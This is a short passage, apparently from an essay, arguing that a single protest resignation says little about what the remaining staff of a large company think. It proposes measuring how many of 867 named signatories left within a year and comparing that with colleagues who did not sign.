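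A single resignation is also weak evidence of what the remaining staff think. A company of more than 5,000 people will include a few who are far more frightened than the rest, and they are the most likely to resign in protest even if most of their colleagues are calm. The rate of departures would be more informative. Since 867 of the original signatories gave their names, a researcher could find out how many had left their companies a year later, compare that rate with the rate among colleagues in similar jobs who hadn't signed, and ask those who left what they had seen that made them leave.
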